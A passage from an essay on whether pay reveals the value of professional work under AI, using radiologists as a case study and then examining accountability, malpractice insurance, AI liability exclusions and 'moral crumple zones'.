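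This is a plausible account of why valuable work might pay badly, but the 19 per cent pay gap is weaker evidence for it than its size suggests. When Folbre and colleagues followed the same people as they moved between care and business services, the gap shrank to 3 per cent, so most of the original difference may reflect who works in each sector. But only about 1,550 women and 700 men moved, and they were not typical of their colleagues. Folbre and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the nature of care work causes the low pay. Reassuring patients could be very valuable despite the low wage, but the wage doesn't prove that the market undervalues it.

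### Effects on people outside the sale

Even a price that perfectly reflected what the buyer wanted would leave out effects on people outside the transaction, which economists call externalities. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) collects estimates of these effects for several US professions. The last column of the table shows the estimated benefit or harm to the rest of society for each dollar the profession earns.

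| Profession | Median income, 2005 | Effect on others per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $113,000 | −$0.10 |
| Finance | $85,000 | −$0.33 |
| Engineering | $73,000 | +$0.15 |
| Research | $62,000 | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | $43,000 | +$2.28 |

If these figures were right, each dollar a teacher earns would come with more than two dollars of benefit to other people, while each dollar earned in finance would cost other people 33 cents. The finance figure depends on counting the extra fees investors pay to try to beat the market as a pure loss to society. The research figure comes from what people would pay for the longer lives that medical research has made possible.

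Lockwood and colleagues call the estimates highly uncertain, and some are fragile. The figure for law comes from comparing economic output across countries with different numbers of law students, and those countries could differ in many other ways. For research, counting only the benefits of universities to nearby companies would reduce the figure from $9.28 to about $1.50. The teaching figure compares what schooling adds to people's earnings with what teachers earn, but much of that gain goes to the pupils themselves rather than to outsiders. Part of the gap arises because a year of school, like water, can be worth far more to the person who gets it than it costs. The order of the professions is therefore less certain than the general point that pay can be far above or far below social benefit.

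### What a price does establish

When two people freely agree on a price, the buyer expects the whole service to be worth at least that much, and the seller prefers the money to the alternatives. In a competitive market, the price is also a reasonable guide to what one more unit is worth to buyers. It is a poorer guide to need, because it depends on what people can afford. A wealthy client may pay $300 for an hour of legal advice that would make much more difference to a tenant with no money who is facing eviction.

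Estimating the value of one duty from the price of a service usually requires a second price. Suppose a client can buy an AI-drafted will for $20, or the same will with an hour of a lawyer's time for $300. If the client understands both offers and chooses the lawyer, the lawyer's hour is worth at least $280 to them. If they choose the AI draft alone, the hour is worth at most $280 to them. This choice is much more direct evidence about the value of the remaining duties than a steady wage, and it doesn't require any assumption about what clients wanted before AI.

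A client who pays for an hour of a lawyer's time on a will may want the advice, the comfort of talking to someone, or somebody to sue if the will turns out to be invalid. The payment alone doesn't show which. To find out how much the last of these matters, a law firm could offer the same advice with and without liability for mistakes, and see how much more clients would pay for the advice with liability.

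## Radiologists as a test case

Radiologists are the usual example of professionals who kept their jobs after AI learned to do their visible task. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to a coyote that has gone over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

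Hinton's ten-year forecast period ended in 2026. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI in the future. His forecast has held up fairly well on tests of image analysis, but his career advice has not, because American hospitals are short of radiologists and pay them more than almost any other doctors.

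### Training places, vacancies and pay

New doctors in the United States get their training posts through an annual process called the Match. In 2026 it offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology, up from 1,210 in 2025 and 1,132 in 2022, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*. It offered another 238 in interventional radiology, where doctors use live images to guide procedures inside the body. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) puts the combined total at 1,478, up 5 per cent from the year before.

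The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026. Fear of AI may have deterred some people, but the figures don't show why the number fell. There were still about 1.4 applicants for each place, and programmes filled 97.6 per cent of places. The number of places therefore seems to limit the supply of new radiologists more than lack of interest does.

RadBoard, a recruiting platform, counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, and employers had been advertising 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent in ten years.

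Published figures for radiologists' average pay differ because the surveys cover different years and doctors. Deena Mousa's 2025 Works in Progress article, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, uses Medscape's figure of $520,000. Medscape, a medical news website, surveyed about 220 radiologists between October 2024 and January 2025, so the figure mostly reflects 2024 earnings. Medscape later corrected an error in its statistical model, which raised the average slightly, according to Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*.

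The $571,000 comes from Medscape's next survey, which covered 2025 earnings and included about 177 radiologists (Stempniak, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). Doximity, a professional network for doctors, has published almost the same figure, but for 2024 (Allegretto, *Doximity*). AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* gives Doximity's figure for 2025.

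| Survey | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Medscape, April 2025 | Income, mostly in 2024 | $520,000 |
| Medscape, corrected July 2025 | The same | $526,000 |
| Medscape, April 2026 | Income in 2025 | $571,000 |
| Doximity, 2025 report | Income in 2024 | $571,749 |
| Doximity, 2026 report | Income in 2025 | $609,684 |
| RadBoard, early 2026 | Highest salary offered in job adverts | $672,000 |

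Medscape's samples are small, but its survey and Doximity's both show radiologists' pay rising much faster than the average doctor's. In 2025 radiologists' pay rose by about 9 per cent in Medscape's data and 6.6 per cent in Doximity's, while the average for all doctors rose by 3 and 2 per cent respectively. Mousa calculated that the $520,000 was already over 48 per cent more than radiologists earned in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

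Other specialists' pay also rose in the same Medscape survey, by 10 per cent for cardiologists and by 8 per cent for orthopaedic specialists, anaesthetists and emergency doctors. None of them reads scans for a living, so whatever raised their pay could account for most of the radiologists' increase too.

### Benchmarks and hospitals

Mousa gives three explanations for why AI hasn't replaced radiologists: it does worse in hospitals than on benchmarks (standardised tests of performance), law and insurance limit its use, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

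By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most were designed to detect one condition in one type of image. About 60 per cent of the models covered stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. A model's accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points when researchers tested it on scans from other hospitals. Developers often train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which leaves out many of the cases that doctors find hard. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

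Mammography, the X-ray examination of breasts for cancer, has the longest record of software that did well in trials and badly in clinics. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. In 2001 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began paying for its use, and radiologists received $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms.

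Researchers then examined about 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. A review of other studies compared the software with having a second person read every mammogram. Clinics using the software called back 10 per cent more patients but found no more cancers, while those using a second reader found more cancers and called back slightly fewer patients.

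How radiologists used the software may explain part of the disappointment. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's marks identified barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without the marks found 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that doctors took the absence of a mark to mean the film was clear.

Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. For years before that, it had paid for software that research had found to be of little or no use, and most radiologists had used it. Neither the extra $7 nor the widespread use was good evidence that the software helped patients.

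### Law, insurance and the final read

The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report when the software only assists. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, which includes recognising images it can't handle and refusing to read them. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed.

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final read. Suppose one of them pays a hospital $100 for a scan, and the hospital gives $30 of that to the radiologist. If the hospital let AI do the final read, it would save the $30 but lose the $100, so it would keep the radiologist even if the AI never made a mistake.

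### How much of the job is reading scans

Mousa's third explanation relies on a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. The radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised examinations, discussed results with other doctors, taught, and checked which scans colleagues had ordered. If AI read the scans, they could spend more time on those duties.

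The 36 per cent figure is easy to misread. A reader of Works in Progress commented that the study's total included meals and personal time, and that conversations with colleagues took only 17.8 per cent of the day. Most of the rest, the reader said, went on teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do.

Reading took 36.4 per cent of the day and conversations 17.8 per cent, leaving 45.8 per cent for everything else. If meals, personal time, teaching and procedures came to 30 per cent of the day, reading took 52 per cent of the remaining time, and if they made up the whole 45.8 per cent, it took 67 per cent. Reading scans was therefore probably most of the job for a radiologist who neither taught nor did procedures.

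The market for remote radiologists also counts against the idea that hospitals now pay mainly for duties other than reading scans. A consultant quoted by Stempniak said the large amount of remote work was one reason for the specialty's high pay. A radiologist working from home can telephone a surgeon, but can't examine a patient or insert a catheter. If reading had become nearly worthless to hospitals, they would have little reason to compete for radiologists who do little else.

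### Radiologists and AI working together

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether AI helps radiologists read X-rays better. They recruited 227 radiologists from companies that provide remote reading and gave them chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays alone, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against diagnoses from five experienced chest specialists.

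The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. If a radiologist and the AI are both responding to the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than the radiologist may think. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

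That conclusion suggests that reading is a weak bundle, at least between cases, because a hospital could separate the cases AI handles well from the rest. But the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, which supports Garicano's claim that someone who knows the patient's record reads the scan better. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, all of which a hospital could in principle give to an AI. The experiment used a 2019 model that was given only the X-ray, so the results are a poor measure of what AI can do now.

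In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 hospital scans that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024. The scans were for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospital system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert.

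Over the whole period with AI, radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of its negative results and 84 per cent of its positive ones. In the first year, they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have checked it less carefully. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them.

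Later scans suggest that radiologists were right to reject many of the AI's alerts, but not all of them. When a radiologist had rejected an alert and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the later scan 31 per cent of the time, and neither found one 65 per cent of the time. However, some clots could have formed or dissolved between scans.

Each radiologist signed an average of 5.3 of these scans a month before AI and 10.4 after, while death rates stayed about the same. The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis also barely changed, going from 3.57 hours to 3.72. The study is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that AI doubled radiologists' productivity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention staffing changes and long-term trends as other possible reasons for the increase in scans signed.

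Both probably matter. The system's monthly total had already grown from about 300 scans in 2013 to about 900 in 2020. Before AI, 309 radiologists signed these scans, compared with 187 afterwards, partly because the earlier period was longer. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's workload, so the radiologists may have been reading fewer scans of other kinds.

For the typical radiologist, 99.7 per cent of the AI tool's alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so it worked mostly as a second opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI might have helped by sorting the queue, but if the tool saved radiologists time, it probably did so in some other way.

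### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the success of radiologists may point to a flaw in the theory that jobs are bundles of tasks. In a comment that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in June 2025, Narayanan wrote that radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were growing, although as far as he could tell there was "no identified 'task' at which human radiologists beat AI." He suspects most people would deny that automating a list of well-defined tasks could automate their own job. They find such lists more convincing for other people's jobs, because they don't know those jobs well enough to notice what is missing.

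His premise is too strong as a description of the whole job, since interventional radiologists do procedures with their hands. It is more plausible for reading scans, but even there a list of tasks can be misleading. Suppose a hospital runs 50 models on every scan, each looking for a different condition, and each raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, 64 per cent of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. Even if every model is more accurate than a radiologist at its own task, somebody still has to work out which alarms are real.

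In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said that tools for detecting conditions and prioritising scans can slow down radiologists, who have to check which detections are true.

A defender of the task theory could add "sort out conflicting alarms" to the list and keep the theory. Task lists do have ordinary gaps like this, as the TaskNet interviews found in other occupations. Narayanan's objection is more serious if every new list leaves out something else the job depends on, because then we couldn't use any list to judge when AI can replace the worker. One way to test this would be to have AI do everything on a detailed list in a working radiology department and record what went wrong.

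The growing number of radiologists doesn't settle the matter, because Medicare would still require a doctor to do the final read even if the list of tasks were complete and AI were better at all of them.

### Image-reading AI in late 2026

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not patients with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal.

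Many mammograms could qualify to be cleared by AI alone. European programmes usually have two people read each one, and Vara says that about 97 per cent are normal. A programme that screens 10,000 women this way needs 20,000 readings. If AI cleared 6,000 of the mammograms and two radiologists read each of the others, the programme would need 8,000, or 60 per cent fewer.

The certificate permits this but doesn't show that anyone is doing it. Vara said that programmes would not adopt the system immediately, and that some countries' screening guidelines don't yet allow it. According to Vara, its main study of 460,000 women in Germany found that AI raised the cancer detection rate and reduced radiologists' workload. But Constantin points out that the study tested a different way of using the software, so it is less direct evidence for leaving normal mammograms unread.

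Vara also says that its algorithms' accuracy was not the main obstacle to certification. It had to deal with changes in performance when equipment or patients changed, and with the European Union's requirement for human oversight. Its solution was a system that tracks results at each site and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* also reports that performance drifted, and recommends adjusting the software to local conditions in stages. The gap between performance in tests and in hospitals remains, but companies have started to manage it instead of keeping a radiologist on every case.

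In the United States, the newest products mostly help radiologists write reports. In June 2026, the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to a tool from Aidoc that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. Also in June, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners launched a reporting system built around AI and said that thousands of radiologists in affiliated practices were already using it, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026).

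AI is also doing things that radiologists were not doing before. In November, the FDA cleared software that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a three-dimensional mammogram (Hall, 2026, *Mammography News*). This gives clinics another service to sell, and could create more work for radiologists if women at high risk then have more scans.

WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" practices, which organise radiologists' work around AI from the start, claim to make radiologists more efficient and in some cases to improve diagnosis. If the claims are right, these practices should need fewer hours of radiologists' time per scan than other practices with similar patients and accuracy. Figures on those hours would be more informative than the number of AI tools a practice uses.

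AI that clears normal scans could affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. In October, the breast imaging specialist Wendie Berg suggested that autonomous AI could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" because employers increasingly pay breast radiologists by volume (Diagnostic Imaging, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026).

Suppose a radiologist earns $10 per mammogram, and 60 per cent of mammograms take one minute to read while the rest take five. The radiologist earns about $231 an hour. If AI takes all the quick ones and the fee stays the same, hourly earnings fall to $120, although the remaining work is harder. An hourly wage would avoid that drop, but the programme might then hire fewer radiologists.

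### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence best supports the explanation that radiologists' pay is high because demand for them is growing while supply grows slowly. Vacancies, steady competition for training places and large pay rises all fit this explanation. Mousa describes a precedent in the switch from film to digital images. Within a year, one hospital's radiologists became 27 per cent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans, but none lost their jobs. Across the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, as faster results made scans more useful to other doctors. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have added to demand since then, so later growth doesn't show that AI has had the same effect.

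The legal explanation is also well supported for the United States, but it makes the other explanations harder to test. Since hospitals can't collect Medicare's payment without a doctor's final read, their decision to keep radiologists doesn't show whether they would trust AI to work alone. They would employ a radiologist to sign the report whether they trusted AI with half of all chest X-rays or with none.

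There is strong evidence that older AI tools do worse in hospitals, but much weaker evidence that this explains why radiologists still read nearly everything in late 2026. European regulators now accept that AI can close some cases by itself. The idea that radiologists are safe because most of their work is something other than reading images has the least support, given how the 2012 study counted their time and how much hospitals pay for remote reading. Other duties may still protect radiologists who do procedures or spend much of the day advising colleagues.

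The case is therefore a poor test of the argument from pay to value, whose first premise is that AI already does the visible task cheaply and to the buyer's standard. According to a 2024 estimate, 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all, and those who did generally still read the scans themselves. Hospitals have paid radiologists to read scans all along, yet Huang treats their pay as evidence that reading was never their purpose.

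European breast screening could provide a better test. If some programmes let AI clear normal mammograms and similar ones don't, researchers could compare how many radiologists each employs, what they earn and how they spend any time saved. If employment fell only in the programmes that used AI this way, that would suggest the jobs had depended on radiologists doing the final read. If radiologists' hours and pay held up because they moved to biopsies and consultations, that would be stronger evidence than the American data that these other duties sustain their work and pay.

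## Accountability as something buyers pay for

When a radiologist signs a report, the patient gets a reading of the scan and someone to sue if the reading is wrong. If AI can supply the reading, part of what the radiologist still provides is accountability, which means being the identifiable party others can sue, dismiss, strike off or blame. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relationship with a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or an employer, that can ask what someone did, discuss the answer with them and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. His example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let four barons bring a complaint to the king of England and let a council of 25 use force if he ignored it.

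### Accountability, expertise and authority

Suppose a homeowner hires an engineer to design a steel beam for an extension. Knowing how thick the beam must be is expertise, and going over the calculations again is checking. The engineer is accountable because the homeowner can sue if the ceiling cracks. One person often provides all three, but they can be provided separately. A retired engineer could check the calculations as a favour and accept no liability, while an insurer can pay for a cracked ceiling without knowing anything about beams.

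Authority, by contrast, is the right to decide matters the contract leaves open. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this residual decision rights. If the builders find an old well under one end of the beam, somebody has to decide whether to fill it or move the support, and the contract probably doesn't cover this. Garicano gives the example of an electrician and a plumber who both need the same wall on the same day, when the contract specifies only that the building must be ready in March.

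Garicano argues that whoever holds these rights needs good judgement and must also know things that colleagues won't write down because sharing them would weaken their own bargaining position. The holder must bear the consequences of a bad decision, and people who lose out from a decision must accept it as legitimate. Markus' Academy summarises the last point by saying that people who can't judge an outcome judge the process that led to it.

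### Why an AI agent can't take the blame

A firm can dismiss a manager after a failure, which punishes the manager and signals a change of course. Garicano mentions the audio company Sonos, whose chief executive lost his job after a failed product launch. An AI agent has no such job or reputation to lose. Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI". He also said that staff who worked with AI presented as an employee felt able to shift responsibility onto it.

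The law is also an obstacle. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that a patient can't sue a machine that has no legal personality. Giving AI legal personality would not be enough, according to *Towards Protecting the Injured Party from Errors and Hallucinations of Artificial Intelligence*, because the system would have no assets to compensate anyone with. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes escape its debts by starting another.

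These obstacles could shrink. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers requiring some AI systems to register as legal persons, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable. Garicano agrees that AI could in principle gain the necessary standing, but notes that the company registers, professional licences and courts that support human managers took centuries to build.

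The argument is convincing about AI agents, but it implies less about human jobs than it seems to. Clients can sue a company as well as a person, and a company that used AI for all its work could still have the money to compensate them. Only a person can be dismissed or struck off, but a company may need only one such person. If an insurer replaced 20 claims handlers with AI agents and kept one manager to answer for the agents' work, it would still have someone to dismiss. Accountability protects many jobs only if each person can answer for a limited amount of work.

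### Required signatures and insurance exclusions

Rules in several professions attach a name to a piece of work. In Britain, when a firm audits a company's accounts, a senior auditor signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. American states require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for many buildings, and Medicare's rule on the final read has a similar effect for scans. These signatures are compulsory, like a Dutch notary's deed, so insurance terms are better evidence of what they are worth, because insurers have money at stake and more freedom to choose.

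Some malpractice insurers make human review a condition of cover. Works in Progress quotes wording that it says is now common: "Coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". Under *New policy* (2025), the British organisation Medical Protection will help its member doctors with a case involving AI only if a clinician kept oversight and had the final decision. It won't help a doctor who relied on AI to treat patients outside their own specialty.

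Other organisations are less restrictive. The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and said it would still defend a doctor if a claim involved AI, according to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, covers care involving AI even when staff use a tool in a way their employer hasn't approved.

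Some exclusions go further and deny cover for AI-drafted work even when a professional has read and signed it. The insurer Berkley wrote one for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions cover, which firms buy against mistakes in their professional work. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies to content that the policyholder creates with AI and even to a failure to notice that someone else used AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has also produced three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, but in July 2026 it didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

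Insurers may exclude AI from coverage even if it makes no more mistakes than doctors do, because a single fault can lead to many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim each year. Their insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that harms one patient of each doctor. The average is still $10 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion. *Works in Progress* reports that insurers worry about one broken algorithm harming many patients at once. Human reviewers reduce this risk to the extent that they don't all miss the same fault.

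### AI that comes with indemnity

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and makes a diagnosis without a specialist looking at the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, advertises that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". According to *Works in Progress*, the company carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damages caused by a wrong classification, provided the clinic followed the FDA-approved label. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and the clinic must supply two photographs of a set resolution. If the images are too poor, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

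This is strong evidence that a buyer can get accountability without a professional who answers for each result. But the product has an unusually narrow job. The label lists in advance nearly everything that matters about a valid exam, which leaves few unforeseen decisions. A company would find it much harder to write such terms for an AI that advised on a divorce or managed a building site. The clinic also pays a single price for the exam and the indemnity, which doesn't show how much the indemnity is worth.

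Insurers have begun to sell the protection separately. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents to act on their behalf. The policy covers a business's own losses and claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data or produces inaccurate output (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). The startup Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and back the remaining risk with its own money (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

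If such policies become common, their premiums will give a direct market price for part of what an accountable worker provides. They are too new to show whether the insurers will pay large claims. Harbor's $10 million would cover little of the losses from a fault that hit hundreds of customers in the same week.

### Refunds and penalties for AI errors

Clients have also received refunds from professionals after errors linked to AI. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that don't exist. In 2025 Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract (22 per cent), according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review still stood. Newsday (2025) reports that Deloitte did not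 answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors.

A year later, the government of Western Australia also wanted a refund from Deloitte, for fake references and wrong sums in an AI-aided report on universities (Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Part of what both clients paid for was having somebody to ask for their money back. But they asked a firm rather than an individual consultant, and a software company can give refunds too. The second case also suggests that refunds do little to deter a large firm from such mistakes, although two reports are little evidence of how often it makes them.

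Penalties on individuals are harder to copy. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a foreign lawyer registered in England had lost the right to practise after using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself before a disciplinary tribunal. No insurer can reimburse that penalty. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, warned its members that they remain accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

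### Comparing the premium with the pay

If clients paid a professional mainly for taking on liability, the premium for insuring that liability would be a large part of the professional's price. Medscape reported an income of $520,000 for American radiologists for 2024. If the employer pays the malpractice premium on top of that, it usually adds well under $100,000 a year, though premiums vary a good deal between states.

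| Annual premium | Premium as a share of premium plus pay |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.9% |
| $25,000 | 4.6% |
| $50,000 | 8.8% |
| $100,000 | 16.1% |
| $520,000 | 50% |

The premium would have to equal the radiologist's whole income to make up half of the total. Liability for damages therefore seems to explain only a small part of what hospitals pay radiologists.

The premium leaves out the penalties that fall on the radiologist personally. Suppose that losing their licence would force them into a job paying $320,000 a year less for 20 years, a loss of $6.4 million. At a risk of one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $6,400 a year. Together with a premium of $25,000, that is 5.8 per cent of total pay. A risk ten times as high would raise the share to about 16 per cent, still well under half.

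A more serious weakness of the test is that a premium measures the cost of compensating people for mistakes, while buyers also want fewer mistakes. Suppose AI drafts contracts and makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of them. Each mistake costs the client $10,000, an average of $200 per contract. A lawyer who is afraid of being sued reviews each draft carefully and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, which saves the client $150 per contract. If the client recovers half the cost of the remaining mistakes, the lawyer's insurer pays out $25 per contract. The client therefore gains $175 per contract, seven times what the insurance costs before overheads.

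Most of that gain comes from the review, which takes the lawyer's time and expertise. Accountability gives the client a reason to expect that the lawyer will do the review. It works better as a complement to the lawyer's other duties than as a separate product, and clients may care about it a great deal even if they pay only a small premium for it.

### Signatures without review

If the lawyer signs the same AI drafts without reading them, the mistakes still cost an average of $200 per contract. The client can now recover half of that from the lawyer, but the lawyer has to charge at least $100 to cover it, so the client gains nothing on average. A family might still prefer to pay this small, certain amount because a $10,000 loss could ruin them. A large company that signs thousands of contracts a year has little reason to buy the signature.

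The law may even encourage professionals to sign whatever AI recommends. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) discusses eight situations in which a doctor uses autonomous AI. Legal scholars expected the doctor to face liability in only two. In one, the doctor ignores the AI's correct recommendation of standard care and the patient is harmed. In the other, the doctor follows the AI's incorrect recommendation of something unusual, though mock jurors often excused this. The paper concludes that following a well-validated system should reduce a doctor's legal risk. However, few courts had ruled on such cases, and co-author Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

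If they are right, a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong has a legal reason to keep quiet. The hospital would be paying for a second opinion that rarely differs from the first. The radiologists who rejected many of the AI's blood clot alerts were more useful, since later scans suggest that they were often right. To find out whether its reviewers add anything, a hospital could check how often they overrule the AI and how those cases turn out.

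### People who are there to take the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human absorbs the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it.

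*From Tool to Agent* (2026) found a milder form of this in interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some remained responsible for outcomes after the authority to decide had moved to AI. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns companies against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, because a person in that position is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

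Workload alone can leave someone approving decisions they can't check. A clerk who has to approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the clerk can check only 48 and has to sign the other 152 more or less on trust. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, raises the case of a doctor who may also have no way to verify an AI's recommendation, because it is plausible but based on incomplete laboratory results.

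A job like this gives little reason to hope that accountability will keep professionals well paid. The employer needs somebody willing to put their name on the form and risk being blamed. Unless the rules or the insurer require an expert, many people could do the job, and competition between them would hold down the pay.

### If the law moves liability to vendors

For now, liability for medical AI in the United States falls mainly on doctors. AJMC (2026) reports that malpractice law holds them accountable whether or not they used AI, although hospitals can be liable too. Contracts can reinforce doctors' liability. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

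In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use. Nothing about AI prevents lawmakers from making such a change. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* cites the Montreal Convention on air travel as an example of a law that assigns liability to one class of actors by default.

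Moving liability to AI vendors could eliminate paid work even if AI doesn't improve. Suppose an AI eye exam causes an average of $20 in damages, and a $30 review by a doctor cuts that to $10. A clinic whose insurer insists on the review has to buy it. If the vendor were liable instead, and free to choose, it would drop the review because it would be spending $30 to save $10. The AMA's proposal would spare doctors from blame for errors they couldn't have caught, but it could also remove one of the reasons hospitals pay them to review AI results.

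## Trust, signs of effort and human contact

Most clients never sue their lawyer, and many would pay for more than the finished document even if they couldn't sue. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord might pay a lawyer $300 for a two-page letter of advice. The tenant can't tell whether the advice is right, so part of the price may be for getting it from someone they trust. The details in the letter are evidence that the lawyer read the whole file. The tenant may also prefer to deal with a person.

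AI affects each of these differently. A reliable independent check would reduce what the tenant pays for trust. AI that writes equally detailed letters would make the details useless as evidence of effort. Neither would weaken the tenant's preference for advice from a person, as long as the tenant can tell who is giving it.

### Advice that clients can't check

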